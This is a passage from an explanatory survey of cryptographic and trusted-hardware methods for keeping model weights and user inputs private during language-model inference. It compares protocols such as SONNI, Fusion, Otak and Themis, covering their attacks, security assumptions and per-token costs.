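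The server receives the data and the weights only in encrypted form, so an honest-but-curious server learns neither. This is the protection a model owner wants when renting outside machines.

### One false message

The same protocol fails if the server returns the encrypted weights in step 2 instead of the encrypted answer. The provider cannot tell the difference, because the client's encryption still hides the contents, so it helps decrypt its own weights, which the client then reads. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The server and the client can repeat it until they have the whole model.

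The provider could inspect each answer before releasing it, but that would reveal the client's results. SONNI adds a check that keeps them private. One ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots, and the provider secretly places test inputs in some of them. The server unknowingly computes a test function on these along with the real answer. The provider releases the last piece of information needed to read the answer only if the client returns a hash of the correct test results, and otherwise stops.

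Sperling and Kulkarni report a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ and a loss of only 0.2 per cent of the capacity for processing inputs together. That probability presumably applies to a server that replaces the whole result. If the tests fill about one slot in 500, a server that replaced only a single slot with a weight would usually miss them.

Their comparison also used a model with 32,000 weights. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier sections is more than two million times as large.

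For secret-shared weights, a deviation can be as simple as adding 1 to a share. In the first example, host A would report 7 instead of 6, and the answer would become 4 instead of 3. This error only spoils the result, but a host that colludes with a user may be able to choose errors that make the answers reveal something about the weights.

Assuming an honest-but-curious host thus allows a more efficient protocol, but the security proof covers only hosts that follow the protocol. Most researchers accept this trade-off. Das and colleagues count 55 semi-honest systems and only four designed for malicious parties, with three unclear.

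*Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) is designed to handle a malicious server. The client mixes several copies of each real question with public examples whose answers it knows, shuffles them all, and runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol on each. If three copies of one question are mixed with seven public examples, a server trying to falsify the answer must pick exactly those three out of ten. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 120, and larger batches make it much smaller.

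Fusion was 48 times as fast as LevioSA, an earlier protocol designed to withstand malicious parties, and used about 1/31 of the traffic. But one test with ResNet50, an image classifier, still took 8.7 minutes and transferred 10.1 GiB over a long-distance network.

Fusion's checks protect the client from a server that cheats or substitutes a poor model. The server supplies the model, so Fusion does not hide the weights from the host. The method also suits classifiers better than language models, because an open question has no single known answer to compare with the model's output.

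### Small trusted hardware as a helper

Otak combines secret sharing with a little trusted hardware. The model owner uploads one share of the weights to Microsoft's cloud and one to Amazon's, and the user does the same with the input. The clouds need random material, similar to Beaver triples, for each calculation. TEEs prepare part of it in advance, so neither the weights nor the inputs enter a TEE.

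This allows the trusted program to be short. Nawaz and colleagues needed fewer than 1,300 lines of code, at most a fourteenth as many as earlier TEE systems. Earlier two-server systems sent over 6 GB for one answer from ResNet-32, a small image classifier. Otak's computing and network costs were between 5.4 and 385 times lower than theirs, depending on the model. Its tests date from 2020 and covered image and speech recognition, so they provide little evidence about modern language models.

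Each cloud can use TEEs from three manufacturers, and the design stays secure if an attacker breaks only one manufacturer's products. This protection looked stronger before the memory-bus attacks of 2025, which affected both Intel and AMD. A host that broke two of the three might learn the random material and use it to unmask intermediate results.

MOSAIC relies more on trusted hardware. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hides both the user's input and the model from untrusted GPUs, which do most of the multiplication for a trusted GPU. The test model had 72 billion weights, far more than any purely cryptographic system has handled. The trusted GPU took 43 milliseconds per generated token.

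MOSAIC's whole step took longer. Merbaum and colleagues report that their own system, Maverick, generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC and spent at least 19 milliseconds of trusted time on each, so MOSAIC must have needed at least 190 milliseconds per token. It used three untrusted GPUs, and it adds noise to the results without checking them. MOSAIC could still be fast enough for a chat service, but it requires a trusted GPU nearby. If that GPU is on the host's premises, trusting it requires attestation again.

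| System | Input hidden from | Weights hidden from | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | The server | The user | Both parties follow the protocol |
| Protocol before SONNI | The provider and the server | The client and the server | The server follows the protocol |
| SONNI | The provider and the server | The client and the server | The check catches a server that deviates |
| Fusion | The server | The client | The client follows the protocol |
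| Otak | Both clouds and the model owner | Both clouds and the user | The clouds follow the protocol and do not collude |
| MOSAIC | The untrusted GPUs | The untrusted GPUs | A trusted GPU is available |

### How long does one token take?

The most recent large results come from homomorphic encryption. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, which ran all 32 layers of an 8-billion-weight model on one H100. With a 128-token input, it was 4.51 times as fast as THOR, an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, so Themis took about 366 seconds.

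*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes AR-HE, which also chooses each new token under encryption, so the user can stay offline until the answer is complete. On GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, its optimisations reduced the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072 and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544. For an 8-billion-weight model, AR-HE's formula predicts 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token.

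The other figures in this table come from Das and colleagues:

| System | Who computes | Weights in the model | Time per token | Traffic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 2024 | Two parties, with keys from a dealer | 7–13 billion | 23–38 seconds, without preparing the keys | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA, 2023 | Three servers | 7 billion | 164 seconds, after the first token | 2.1 GB |
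| BumbleBee, 2025 | Client and model server | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |
| NEXUS, 2025 | One server | 7–8 billion | 52 seconds in a batch of 32, about 28 minutes alone | Not stated |
| Themis, 2026 | One server | 8 billion | About 366 seconds for a 128-token input | Not stated |
| AR-HE, 2026 | One server | 0.124 billion | 544 seconds, after the prompt | None until the answer is complete |

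At PUMA's speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 23 hours. SIGMA looks much faster, but its dealer has to prepare hundreds of gigabytes of keys for one query. The dealer also knows the random numbers used to make the keys, so it must not collude with either party, and Otak uses TEEs for this role.

Only the designs that secret-share the weights suit an owner who wants outsiders to run the model. NEXUS and Themis encrypt the user's data but let the server read the weights. Encrypting the weights as well would slow both systems further, since multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number.

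The table's rows are also hard to compare. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, compared with nearly 14 in the table. Different networks or input lengths might explain the gap. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

No conventional cryptographic system in their review had run a model with more than 13 billion weights under full protection from start to finish, except for a 16.4-billion-weight model that uses only some of its weights for each token. They therefore projected the time and data needed for a 70-billion-weight model from results for smaller ones. SIGMA would need about 115 seconds and 58 GB of traffic per token, plus 1.4 TB of keys that would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. PUMA would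 need 27 minutes per token and BumbleBee 2.3 hours.

Ordinary inference takes tens of milliseconds per token at that size, so the gap is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. By comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that confidential H100s lost 4 to 8 per cent of throughput in its tests.

The cryptography is improving. *FuseFSS* (2026) made SIGMA's approach 25.7 per cent faster on BERT-large, a model with about 340 million weights, and reduced its keys from 49 GB to 37 GB. *SecureRouter* (2026) sends each encrypted request to the smallest suitable model, which reduced delays by a factor of up to 1.95. But closing the gap for a model with 70 billion weights would take five to eight more improvements as large as Themis's, and they would all have to work together.

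For now, secret sharing might suit an owner with a small, valuable classifier and users who can tolerate slow responses. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that most evaluations still only cover models up to BERT's size.

### Why a proof of correct inference does not hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a user that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and attaches a proof to each answer, which the user checks against the commitment. If a host served a cheaper model instead, as happened to the client that asked NEAR AI for DeepSeek-V3.1, it could not produce a valid proof.

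A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the weights from the host that runs the model. "Zero-knowledge" means that the person who checks the proof learns nothing beyond the claim being proved. The host constructs the proof, and for that it needs the weights and the results of every layer. It can copy the weights and keep issuing valid proofs.

Faster proofs would still leave the host holding readable weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of up to 15 minutes for one token of a 13-billion-weight model. Merbaum and colleagues report that Anthropic's FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of Llama 4, a 400-billion-weight model, and that checking the proof took about 21 seconds. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) considers real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

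The label "ZK" (zero-knowledge) can also mislead because people often apply it to proofs that are only succinct, meaning short and quick to check (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A succinct proof need not hide anything, so a model owner should also find out whether it reveals information about the weights to users.

Several fast systems avoid the question by assuming that the weights are public. Two examples are Maverick and the protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026). Both let a user hide a prompt from a server and check the server's answers.

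Proofs could still help protect secret weights if the hosts hold only shares or ciphertexts. Each host would prove that it had followed the protocol, which would expose a server that returned encrypted weights in place of an answer. The sharing or encryption would keep the weights secret, and the proofs would add work to a calculation that is already thousands of times too slow.
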